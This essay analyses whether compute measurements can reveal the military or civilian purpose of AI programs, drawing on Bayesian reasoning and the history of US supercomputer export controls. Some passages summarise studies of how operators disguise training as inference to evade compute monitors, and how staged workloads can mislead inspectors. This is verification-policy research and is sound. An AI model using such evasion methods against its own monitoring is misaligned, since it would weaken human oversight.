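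Even a perfect meter on Anthropic's own clusters would probably have missed the event, because the company delivers a finished model to the department or its contractor, and the model runs on their systems. A meter on those systems might have recorded a burst of inference on 3 January, but a model uses its chips in the same way whether it is summarising a shipping report or picking out a building in a list of possible targets.

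Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* explains why reading the text might not settle the matter either. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describes systems that compile lists of targets for a human to approve, where the human makes the decision but comes to depend on the machine's choices. If Claude sorted intelligence and flagged particular people, it might be hard to say where analysis ended and targeting began. The article adds that a system able to coordinate agents to fix a program could also coordinate them to map an insurgent group's supply chain.

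Anthropic built Claude as a commercial product, and businesses supplied about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in early 2026. An inspector who measured the share of computation serving outside customers would have found good evidence of an economic purpose, and would have been right. But the military was also a customer, and the computation that produced the model months earlier could not have revealed what the military intended to do with it in January.

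Even with better information about Claude's role, people could still disagree about the raid. American officials could describe the capture of a man facing criminal charges as law enforcement. Venezuela and Cuba, which reported dozens of deaths among their soldiers and security personnel, had good reason to call it an attack.

### Computations that point to one use

Some computations are much less ambiguous in purpose. If a laboratory trains a model to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, or to keep a missile's infrared sensor fixed on an aircraft, it is very probably doing military work. Few civilian products need such a model, and few civilians could obtain the data to train one. An inspector who saw the training data would know the model's subject matter and most of its function.

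These computations are often small, partly because the data are scarce. A navy can't collect recordings of foreign submarines from the internet the way a language-model developer collects text. The task is also narrow, so the model doesn't have to learn history or programming. If the model has to run inside a torpedo or a missile, the available space and power also limit its size.

Suppose a sonar model has 100 million weights and learns from recordings divided into 10 billion short pieces, each treated as a token. By the standard approximation, training takes

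6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

One chip from the example cluster, at 40 per cent utilisation, could finish the training in a little over four hours. Repeating the training 1,000 times to try out different designs would use about 0.02 per cent of the cluster's total compute over 90 days. The engineers could also do all of it on a few servers at a naval laboratory, where an inspector of large clusters would never look.

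The details of a cyberweapon's target can also reveal its purpose. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before it acted. If an inspector found AI agents practising on an exact copy of the control system of a neighbouring country's power grid, defence would be an implausible explanation unless the neighbour had asked for help. The same practice on a copy of the country's own grid could easily be explained as defence, so the inspector would have to work out whose grid had been copied.

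However, a large training run can have a specifically military purpose. A military could train a large model on decades of satellite images and intercepted messages, or train agents in millions of simulated air battles, where the simulator supplies as much data as the chips can process. Such a program might be large enough for any compute meter to detect, but the meter would record only a large training run. An inspector would need to see the data or the simulator to learn that the program was military.

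The timing of a computation can occasionally reveal its function, even to an observer with no access to the data. National weather services run their forecasting models on a fixed daily schedule, so a cluster that performs the same non-AI calculation at the same hours every day may well be forecasting the weather. An operator could imitate the schedule to disguise other work, but an honest operator's forecasting would be fairly easy to recognise. Even then, the forecasts have both civilian and military users, including farmers, airlines and air forces.

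A navy could use the same sonar model to protect its own ports or to hunt a rival's missile submarines, so the computation can leave the navy's intentions in doubt. Jervis described much the same ambiguity.

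## The argument that no compute metric can settle purpose, premise by premise

The encryption papers, the PHP audit and the sonar model all involved computation that could serve more than one end. Examples like these can't rule out that somebody will one day find a metric that separates those ends. A general argument might, and it needs four premises:

1. Compute observables depend on purpose only through the workload, meaning the calculations the chips perform.
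2. Programs with different purposes can run the same workload.
3. An inspected party can choose workloads that look harmless.
4. Sponsors may not have decided on a purpose, or may change it after the computation ends.

The argument concludes that compute observables alone cannot settle a program's purpose. Compute observables are what an inspector can measure about the computing from outside the research itself, such as power draw, chip-hours or network traffic volume. Purpose here means the sponsors' intention, whether economic, defensive or offensive. The argument is weaker for subject matter and function because, for example, a program about viruses usually has to process data about viruses, so its workload reveals its subject.

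Premises 1 and 2 nearly establish the conclusion on their own. If an attack program and a defence program run the same workload, a meter cannot distinguish them. But premise 2 is only that such programs can run the same workload, not that they always do. This rules out proving a program's purpose from measurements, but inspectors rarely expect proof. Baker and colleagues thought that 90 per cent confidence might be enough for checking compliance with an agreement. Whether measurements could ever give that much confidence about purpose is a question of probability.

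### What one signal is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence on an estimate:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For simplicity, suppose every program is either offensive or defensive, and an inspector starts with a 20 per cent probability that a rival's program is offensive. The inspector then finds that nearly all the cluster's inference is internal. Suppose this is true of 95 per cent of offensive programs and 90 per cent of defensive ones.

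Out of 100 such programs, 20 are offensive, and 19 of those show the signal. The other 80 are defensive, and 72 of those show it. So 91 programs show the signal, and 19 of the 91, or 20.9 per cent, are offensive. The formula gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 (20 to 80) by the likelihood ratio of about 1.06 (95 ÷ 90) gives odds of 0.264, which is a probability of 20.9 per cent. The finding raises the estimate by less than one percentage point, though an official who heard only that 95 per cent of offensive programs show the signal might be alarmed.

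A signal that appears in 60 per cent of offensive programs and 3 per cent of defensive ones has a likelihood ratio of 20. It would raise the odds that a program is offensive from 0.25 to 5, which is a probability of 83 per cent. To reach 90 per cent from the same starting point, the inspector would need a likelihood ratio of 36.

These percentages are invented, and a real inspector would have trouble measuring the true ones, because that would take a sample of AI programs whose purposes were already known, including a fair number of offensive ones. If the true figures were 90 per cent for offensive programs and 95 per cent for defensive ones, the same signal would lower the estimate to 19.1 per cent. An inspector who didn't know which figure was higher wouldn't know whether to raise the estimate slightly or lower it.

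### From purpose to workload to meter

Premise 1 describes a chain:

purpose → workload → reading

A chip's power draw depends on the operations it performs, the numbers it performs them on and the data it moves. The sponsors' plans for the result can affect power draw only by changing these. Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry content-agnostic because it records physical effects such as heat and power, whatever the model is learning.

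Information theory has a result about chains like this, the data-processing inequality:

I(purpose; reading) ≤ I(purpose; workload)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The inequality means that measuring a workload cannot provide more information about purpose than the workload contains. In the example, the inspector starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the program is offensive. Learning whether the signal is present reduces this by about 0.004 bits on average. If the workload differs between the two kinds of program only in how often this signal appears, no instrument could extract more than that from it.

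The same limit applies to likelihood ratios, and the proof is short. To find how often offensive programs produce a particular reading, add up the contributions of all the workloads they might run:

P(reading | offensive) = sum over workloads of P(reading | workload) × P(workload | offensive)

By premise 1, a given workload produces a given reading equally often whoever runs it, so each term in the sum for defensive programs has the same first factor as the matching term for offensive programs. Only the second factor, how common the workload is, can differ. If no workload is more than k times as common among offensive programs as among defensive ones, then no term in the offensive sum is more than k times the matching defensive term, and the offensive total is at most k times the defensive total. The reading's likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed k.

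Suppose 60 per cent of offensive programs and 30 per cent of defensive ones have some feature in their workload, and the initial estimate of the probability that a program is offensive is 20 per cent. If a perfect meter detects the feature, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 33 per cent. A meter that is right nine times in ten gives a positive reading for 58 per cent of offensive programs and 34 per cent of defensive ones, so a positive reading raises the estimate to 30 per cent. Perfecting that meter would therefore add three percentage points, which is the most that measuring this feature more accurately could add.

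Real instruments lose a lot of information at this step. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector who measures a chip's electricity use may learn only a list of things it could have done, such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was running inference. The operator then accounts for the chip by producing the results of one item on the list. This makes cheating possible. If one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B, an operator could report the 100-unit job on each while actually doing the 200-unit jobs, and so hide as much work as it declared. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only combinations that make roughly full use of the servers.

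An opponent of premise 1 might reply that a precise enough instrument would reveal more than the type of workload. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a model's text from a record of which experts it used, and a sensor might one day obtain such a record from outside. That text could include an order to find weaknesses in a neighbouring country's power grid.

The reply is correct about what an instrument might do, but it doesn't break the chain. The text is part of the workload, so the sensor would only bring the inspector closer to the limit set by the inequality. An inspector who reads the instructions people give to research agents is also reading the research rather than accounting for compute, and the inspected party would have the same reasons to refuse as if the inspector had asked for the documents. There seems to be a general trade-off between how much an inspection reveals and how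 much access it requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying chip activity from measures such as power consumption will be difficult against a well-resourced state, and more feasible if the inspector gets temporary access to the code.

A computation's surroundings can also be evidence of its purpose. A cluster on the grounds of a weapons laboratory deserves more suspicion than one behind a shopping centre. But location is not a compute metric, so it counts as separate evidence. Suppose the location raises the inspector's estimate that a program is offensive from 20 to 60 per cent. The compute signal seen in 95 per cent of offensive programs and 90 per cent of defensive ones then raises the estimate only to 61 per cent, so nearly all of the increase comes from the location.

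### Differences on average

The three programs with identical ledgers show that the situation described in premise 2 is possible, and the real cases suggest it is common. In Hickey's example, the compute a state sets aside for climate modelling can equally support simulations for military planning.

However, programs with different purposes probably don't divide their compute exactly alike on average. For instance, attack programs might run more simulated networks, and defence programs might run more tests of repaired code. Such a difference would make some likelihood ratios different from 1, and a statistician with enough data could detect it.

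This objection is right, but it is difficult to judge a single program from an average. OpenAI and MiniMax are both commercial companies, yet final training runs took up more than twice as large a share of research compute spending at MiniMax as at OpenAI. If two programs with broadly the same purpose can differ that much, a difference of a few percentage points between attack and defence will be too small to detect against the variation within each group. A drug trial can detect a small average effect by enrolling thousands of patients, but an inspector may have only one rival to examine, with perhaps half a dozen large clusters.

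A more promising idea is to combine many weak signals. Suppose an inspector finds eight, each 1.5 times as common in offensive programs as in defensive ones. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

1.5^8 ≈ 25.6

The odds rise from 0.25 to 6.4, a probability of 86 per cent. Courts convict people on evidence of this kind, even when any single witness might not have been enough.

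Multiplying is only valid if, among programs with the same purpose, the presence of one signal doesn't make another more likely. Signals from one cluster will seldom meet this condition. A laboratory that relies heavily on research agents will have a high share of internal inference, little outgoing traffic for the amount of computation, steady power use at night and a great many short training runs. These look like four findings, but they all follow from one fact about the laboratory. The correct rule for two signals is

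combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second among programs that already show the first

If the second signal always accompanies the first, its own factor is 1 and it adds nothing.

| How the eight signals are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the program is offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25.6 | 86% |
| Each one after the first adds a factor of 1.1 | 2.9 | 42% |
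| All follow from the same fact | 1.5 | 27% |

An inspector who wrongly assumed the signals were independent would be 86 per cent confident when the evidence justified only 27 per cent. The data-processing inequality also applies to all the signals together, since they amount to a single, more elaborate measurement of the workload. If the two kinds of program run the same workloads equally often, the combined likelihood ratio of even a thousand signals is still 1.

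### Staged workloads and pooling

Premise 3 drops the earlier assumption that the inspected party behaves as if nobody were watching. Suppose an inspector discovers a signal that appears in 60 per cent of offensive programs and 3 per cent of defensive ones. Once the sponsors of offensive programs hear of it, they have strong reason to avoid it. If only 6 per cent of their programs still show it, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, and finding the signal raises the estimated probability that a program is offensive to 33 per cent instead of 83.

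Economists study this problem under the name of signalling theory. A sender knows its own type, such as peaceful or hostile, while a receiver can only observe what the sender does. When the two types behave differently, the receiver can tell them apart. When both behave the same way, the result is called pooling, and the receiver learns nothing and goes back to its original estimate. A hostile sender will imitate a peaceful one as long as

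benefit of passing as peaceful > cost of imitation

If a rival's sanctions and countermeasures would cost an attack program $500 million, a disguise that costs $50 million is worth buying. If the disguise cost $600 million, it wouldn't be worth buying, and a harmless appearance would be good evidence of a harmless purpose. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their goals, Yoder (2026) gives the general condition that a signal is credible if it would be costly to a dishonest sender, whatever it costs an honest one.

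An operator can change how its computing looks by running a staged workload, which is computation done mainly for inspectors to see. It might offer a public chatbot at a loss, or run a weather forecast at the same hours every day. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, the whole example cluster costs between $32 million and $65 million for 90 days, so a staged workload that filled half of it would cost at most about $32 million. The operator might recover some of that, because a staged chatbot can have real customers. Even the larger version of the specialising step, which took nearly 14 per cent of the cluster's compute, would leave most of the cluster free to earn money.

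The best evidence against premise 3 comes from Gargiulo and Kulp, who tested four ways of making training look like inference to a current probe, for instance by mixing real training steps with decoy inference. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run that normally takes 30 days would take 42 to 98. The researchers tested each disguise against a detector trained on the other three, and the detector caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The remaining disguise updates only a small set of added weights and hides those updates among inference. The detector caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

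Other results support the same conclusion. Kimpson tried five disguises against a monitor that had been trained only on the declared work, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals that contained forbidden training. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises in the simulated data centre, and the only one that defeated their software was drastically varying the amount of work in each training step. In its strongest form, this disguise hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality.

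A rich state might accept the extra time or hardware needed to disguise a workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that training a model with chips as lightly loaded as they are during inference would take about twice the time or twice the chips, and says this may not be prohibitive for a state. Still, operators can't always disguise one workload as another without much more time or hardware.

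The argument doesn't need that claim. All these experiments measured how much throughput is lost by making training look like inference, which matters if an agreement forbids training. In a country where training is legal, the sponsor of an attack tool has no reason to hide the training. The sponsor can truthfully declare that the cluster is training a model to write software, and the power readings will match the declaration. This loses no throughput because the computation doesn't have to change. Premise 3 therefore holds in the narrower form that an inspected party can, with little loss of throughput, choose among the workloads that peaceful programs also run.

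Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. It is hard to find a sacrifice of compute that a peaceful program would make more willingly than a hostile one. Suppose a government offers to shut down half of its chips. A company that sells access to its models might lose half its sales, while an attack program that already has a good general model, and needs only a small part of the cluster to adapt it, might lose nothing. The offer would then hurt the peaceful program more than the hostile one, which is the opposite of what a credible signal requires. It would be more convincing if the attack depended on having the strongest general model in the world, because a hostile sponsor would then be giving up something it needed.

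Yoder adds that honest states often avoid cooperative gestures because the available ones would leave them vulnerable. A peaceful government might refuse to shut down chips or admit inspectors because it fears falling behind. A hostile government can then refuse too without standing out. Yoder concludes that reassuring an opponent is harder than convincing it of one's willingness to fight, but does not conclude that reassurance is impossible.

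### Ends that change after the computation

Suppose an inspector somehow overcame all this and knew for certain that a program was defensive today. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that its sponsors would turn it to attack, the probability that they would have done so within five years would be

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

or 23 per cent, slightly above the 20 per cent at which the inspector began. No record of the original computation could lower that figure.

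Five per cent a year is another invented number, but Yoder gives a reason why the true rate may be higher for a state that is gaining power. A weak state with hostile goals has to behave well because stronger states can punish it, but it has less to fear as it grows. Its early good behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of how it will behave later. A government that is behind in AI and hopes to catch up is in this position, so a rival would have reason to discount even several years of innocent records.

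Hickey gives an example of how quickly a purpose can change. A state may break into a foreign network for defense, such as to watch for signs of an attack, and later use the same access to attack. Hickey also argues that outsiders can more easily tell civilian from military use when conversion from one to the other is slow, because they have more time to notice the change.

That suggests an objection to premise 4. Armies and factories can also change their purposes, but governments still judge those purposes with some success because the changes leave traces. A car factory needs new machinery, steel and several months to switch to making tanks. An inspector who kept measuring a cluster might likewise notice when it began to do something new, and could then revise the estimate.

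Continued measurement would detect a program's conversion to another purpose if the conversion required a large and unusual computation. Often it doesn't, because the specialising step can be small. Evidence of the decision is more likely to appear in a ministry's orders than in electricity readings.

Premise 4 also has a weakness that the others don't, because it applies to every kind of evidence. A signed order from a head of government proves what that government intended on the day of the signature, but a successor can revoke it. If the possibility of a later change made evidence worthless, nobody could know anything useful about another state's intentions. Premise 4 is better understood as a limit on how long any answer remains valid. That limit is especially severe for compute records because a finished model can outlast the plans of the people who paid for it and costs so little to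 redirect.

### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

People who say that compute metrics can't reveal purpose may mean that the metrics carry no information about purpose (the strong thesis) or only that they cannot settle it (the weak thesis).

The strong thesis is almost certainly false. It requires every possible reading to be exactly as common among offensive programs as among defensive and economic ones, and there is no reason to expect that. For example, a program that goes for years without an outside customer is somewhat less likely to be preparing a product. Measurements can also refute a stated purpose. If a government says that a cluster exists only to answer the public's questions, but sensors show that it spends most of its time training, the inspector would know that the government had lied or made a mistake, though not what the real purpose is.

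The weak thesis holds if it is limited to intention, to compute observables on their own, and to inspected parties who know what the inspector is measuring. Refuting it would require a compute metric with a likelihood ratio of around 36, enough to raise an inspector's estimate that a program is an attack program from 20 to 90 per cent, and evidence that the ratio stayed that high after the sponsors of attack programs had learned of the metric. The experiments by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson did not test for such a metric, so their high accuracies are not evidence for or against the possibility of recognising an attack program. The case against such a metric rests on the reasoning in premises 2 and 3 that some peaceful program seems to need whatever an attack program needs from its chips. Physical quantities can be stronger evidence of purpose, as with uranium enriched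 far beyond what power stations use.

The figure of 36 depends on the inspector's starting probability. If an informer and a set of purchase orders had already raised the probability of an attack program to 80 per cent, a modest compute signal with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would be enough to raise it to 90 per cent, although most of the evidence would have come from elsewhere.

A modest signal can also justify a modest response. For ambiguous findings about compliance, Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a demand that a cluster pause its work. The same scale could serve for questions about purpose. If a reading raised the probability of an attack program from 20 to 33 per cent, it would be reasonable to ask a question, which does little harm if the program is peaceful. The same reading would be a poor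 reason to demand that a rival switch off its machines, because two times in three the program would be no threat.

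## What inspectors of exported supercomputers learned about end use

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States tried to sell supercomputers abroad without helping buyers design weapons. Its officials knew how fast each machine could calculate and usually where it was going. They also wanted to know its end use, which in export control means what the owner does with equipment after delivery.

The same supercomputer could forecast the monsoon or simulate an exploding warhead. In The Washington Post (1990), Gary Milhollin, a law professor who tracked the spread of nuclear weapons, cited a US Department of Energy estimate that engineers had needed about 180 physical tests to design the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon. By the same estimate, computation had since cut the number to fewer than five. A country could build a first atomic bomb without a supercomputer, but it could use one to improve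 its warheads with much less activity that outsiders might notice.

### Speed limits and two kinds of buyer

American export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes how the limits changed. In 1992 a seller needed an export licence for any machine above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 for any above 1,500. From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, a seller needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, but only above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian.

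Between those two limits, the seller had to decide which kind of buyer it had. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that some officials and industry representatives doubted that companies could do this, particularly in China. The government sometimes had information about a buyer that the seller lacked.

A computer's speed could not have replaced this judgement. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony to the Senate, lists militarily useful work by the speed of the computers that did it. Weather forecasting and calculations of a blast's effects on underground structures are both listed at 20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS, and simulations of nuclear blasts at about 10,500 to 21,100 MTOPS. Any speed limit low enough to stop a country from running those simulations would also have stopped it from running its weather forecasts.

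### The Russian laboratories and the law that followed

In October 1996 the US government refused to sell supercomputers to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Officials feared that Russia would use them to improve its arsenal after that year's agreement to end nuclear testing. The laboratories got American machines anyway. GAO counted 17 that went illegally to one laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 and identify the site as Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the computers to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

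A computer made by the American company Sun Microsystems also turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in November 1997. In both cases the violation depended on who had the machine, so nobody had to identify what it had calculated to establish that a violation had occurred.

That same month Congress changed the rules through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. A seller now had to notify the US Department of Commerce before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Other departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the seller needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

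GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that sellers proposed 938 exports in a little over a year, and that the reviewing agencies objected to 101 of them, mostly because the buyer might be involved in military or weapons work. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organisations because of their close ties to the army. Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers that had already received American supercomputers without a licence. The objections reflected suspicions rather than proven violations, based on what the agencies knew about the buyers.

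### A year of favourable visits

In the first year after the law passed, American companies exported 390 of these computers to third-tier countries. Commerce visited 104 of them, or 27 per cent, and reported to Congress that all the visits were favourable.

China had received 191 of the computers, and the Commerce Department had visited one to check how it was used. China did not allow these visits before June 1998, which ruled out checks on 105 machines. A new arrangement then permitted some visits, but it did not cover another 82 machines because they had arrived without a Chinese certificate naming the user. Outside China, the department had checked about half of the computers.

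A favourable visit meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. Commerce had not finished another check, so it did not count it among the 104. That check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, and Commerce opened an investigation.

If the 104 computers had been a random sample, the result would have been fairly reassuring. Suppose 3 per cent of all the exported machines would have failed a visit. The chance of 104 favourable visits in a row would then have been

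0.97^104 ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent, so the true failure rate was probably lower. But a sample with almost nothing from the largest buyer is far from random. The calculation also covers only the kinds of failure that a visitor could notice.

GAO had already concluded in 1998 that Commerce's traditional visits verified where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Officials from the Department of Energy's laboratories, who ran such machines, told the auditors that an owner could easily hide what a computer was used for. They did not think Commerce's visitors could find this out, partly because the visitors had no specific training in computers. An expert could learn more by examining the data on the machine, but that would be expensive and intrusive.

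Suppose ten of 100 exported supercomputers are used for weapons work. Buyers have resold four of them to military laboratories, and the other six are still at the universities that ordered them, where approved staff run the forbidden calculations. Inspectors discover that four computers are missing and pass the remaining 96, including the six used for weapons work. A passed inspection therefore lowers the probability that a computer is used for weapons work only from 10 to about 6 per cent.

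### The inspectors' checklist

Commerce typically sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks at a time, and they also used these trips to check future buyers and explain the rules to local businesses. Their guidelines, which GAO summarises, told them to find out:

- the computer's serial number and whether anyone had upgraded it
- where it was and, if the buyer had resold it, whom to contact
- whether the owner was using it for the stated purpose
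- who could use it remotely, and why
- whether it stood in a secure area, and whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial site
- whether anything else looked inconsistent with the stated use, such as signs of military ownership or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

Only the third item directly concerns use, and an agent without computer training would probably have had to rely on the owner's answer. Most of the other items concern the computer's surroundings. For example, armed guards at a company that claimed to design washing machines would have been good evidence of something odd, whatever the computer was running.

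Strict security is now a much weaker clue to the purpose of an AI program, because any laboratory whose model weights are worth billions of dollars has commercial reasons for it.

### The weather computer in Delhi

India wanted supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, and American officials worried that it would use them for weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the two sides reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Observers widely believed that the United States had dropped its demands that Americans operate the machine and be allowed to inspect it without warning. India had rejected both demands as violations of its sovereignty.

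The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the sale went ahead in 1987 after India settled for a less advanced system than the dual-processor model it had first requested. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the permitted model had the same processors but less capacity (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The computer went to a weather forecasting centre in Delhi. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* says it remained under direct US security until 1994.

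The safeguards seem to have worked at least once. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper report that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The manufacturer, Cray Research, pointed to such reports as proof that safeguards could prevent misuse. Cray wanted to sell more computers, but its example is still the best evidence from this period that a safeguard could control how a computer was used as well as where it was kept.

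The centre's narrow task probably helped. A weather service has one main job and a known staff, so a missile engineer who asks for computing time is easy to recognise. India's next order was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where researchers worked on many subjects. Officials in Washington argued for two years about how to ensure that nobody at the institute used the machine for nuclear weapons or missiles. The Bush administration never settled the dispute, and India, tired of waiting, pulled out in December 1992.

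Milhollin, who opposed the sales, had explained in The Washington Post why inspectors would struggle at such places. The Brazilian company Embraer wanted more computing power and would have been free to calculate how air flows around an aircraft, which takes basically the same calculations as for a missile. The Hebrew University in Jerusalem could have studied nuclear fusion with exactly the computations that a hydrogen bomb requires. An expert who saw the exact shape in an airflow calculation might well have distinguished a wing from a warhead, but the fusion example is harder to dispute.

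### Stronger safeguards on paper

For sensitive sales, Commerce could require the buyer to agree to a security safeguard plan. A plan could limit who used the computer, require someone to inspect its logs and output, allow visits at short notice to review its software, and provide for remote electronic monitoring.

| Safeguard | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visit after delivery | A computer that the buyer had moved or resold | Weapons work at the declared site |
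| Limits on users, including remote ones | Outsiders, such as staff from a missile institute | Weapons work by an approved user |
| Review of usage logs | Unknown users, unexplained hours, unfamiliar programs | Weapons calculations on a permitted program |
| Short-notice review of software | Weapons programs stored on the machine that day | Programs that the owner kept elsewhere |

Officials disagreed about remote access when Cray wanted to sell a computer to Israel. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, Cray thought anyone designing a bomb would avoid an open network for fear of exposing the work. An American official who opposed the sale replied that nobody could safeguard a machine with so many users. The Department of Energy eventually supported the Cray sale but opposed selling smaller computers for use inside the universities, because scientists could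 work on a bomb there with less risk of detection.

Commerce hardly used the stronger measures. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did, and that they did not make short-notice visits or monitor computers remotely. They regarded the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporter's responsibility. The favourable visits of 1998 are therefore good evidence that a quick look at a computer does not reveal its use, but weak evidence of what trained inspectors with full access to logs and software could have found.

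### The Cox Committee's demand for surprise visits

In 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox, which was investigating technology transfers to China, tried to make the checks stricter. USIS Washington File's *White House 5/25 on China Spy Report/Recommendations* (1999) reprints its proposals. China would have until 30 September 1999 to accept unannounced on-site inspections by Americans of both the users and the uses of supercomputers. If China refused, the United States should sell it slower computers, deny licences or take other measures. The committee also wanted an independent study of whether better verification was feasible.

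The existing arrangement gave China almost complete control over end-use checks. Johnson told the Senate that China treated American requests for checks as non-binding and insisted that its own ministry carry them out. American officials could attend only if China invited them. China also refused any check more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could have begun weapons work after that without being inspected.

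Surprise matters because a computer can change jobs within minutes. If a machine does forbidden work 10 per cent of the time, an announced visit will never catch it in the act. One surprise visit has a 10 per cent chance, and five at random times have a 41 per cent chance:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

But the inspector would still have to recognise the work as forbidden.

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Clinton administration replied that it could not obtain unannounced visits in any country and that visiting every site would be wasteful. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue, though some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. Chinese authorities had also denied access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

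The National Journal noted in 1999 that the committee had offered little evidence that China had misused American computers. The criticism was fair, but visits that could not detect misuse would have produced little evidence either way.

### Many small computers in place of a large one

While officials argued about visits, engineers were making the speed limits easier to avoid. India, tired of disputes over American export licences, set aside $10 million to develop its own supercomputers. Within three years its scientists had built the Param by linking as many as 256 small, widely available computers. By 1993, according to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. In April 1998 staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took four days to build a machine called Avalon from personal-computer technology. It cost $150,000 and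 was rated at about 37,900 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers in China.

Four computers rated at 1,900 MTOPS have a combined theoretical speed of 7,600 MTOPS, but a seller could export each of them to a civilian buyer without a licence or even a notification. GAO found that some exporters had withdrawn licence applications and sold machines below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Those sales were legal, and nothing suggests that the buyers linked the machines.

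Linked computers are not always as useful as their combined rating implies, because they lose time exchanging data. Johnson pointed out that solving complex problems also takes suitable software. GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally increased the power of exported machines, and the agencies provided no evidence that any had.

Still, the limits rose quickly. The civilian limit for third-tier countries went from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999 and 20,000 in early 2000. The separate military limit ended later that year, and by 2002 buyers in these countries needed a licence only above 190,000. An ordinary new desktop in 2004 was rated between 6,000 and 12,000. In a 1999 report, the president acknowledged that computers in the newly permitted range still had important military uses, such as developing sensors to hunt submarines, but considered them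 too widely available to control.

### The comparison with AI clusters

An inspector today would know far more about an AI cluster than Commerce's agents knew about a supercomputer, because modern sensors can often distinguish training from inference. Large clusters are also easier to find and harder to move than a single machine. But the use of an AI cluster is probably harder to infer than that of a supercomputer, even for an expert who can see what is running.

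Supercomputers in the 1990s ran programs written for particular problems. A specialist who read a weather program, which calculates with air pressure and humidity, would be unlikely to mistake it for a warhead simulation. The purpose of the fusion calculations was harder to identify because the same program served both civilian and weapons research. This difficulty is normal with a general AI model, which can repair software or attack it.

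The results of AI work are also easier to reuse elsewhere. A weather forecast for Delhi doesn't help anyone design a missile, so controlling access to the weather computer could prevent most misuse. But someone can copy a civilian AI model and turn it into a weapon at another site. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

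Linking machines has become the standard way to build AI systems. In the 1990s, an owner who linked small computers often had to adapt the software, but AI developers already write their training programs to run across thousands of chips. They can therefore get around a limit on the speed of each chip by linking more of the slower ones, as owners could with the old MTOPS limits, though this uses more electricity and is less efficient.

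### Checks on AI chips sold to China

The United States still relies on promises about end use. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Among other conditions, sellers must check their customers and certify that nobody will divert the chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips' performance, according to the law firm Finnegan. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that this test takes place before export, so it can confirm what a chip can do but not how anyone later uses it.

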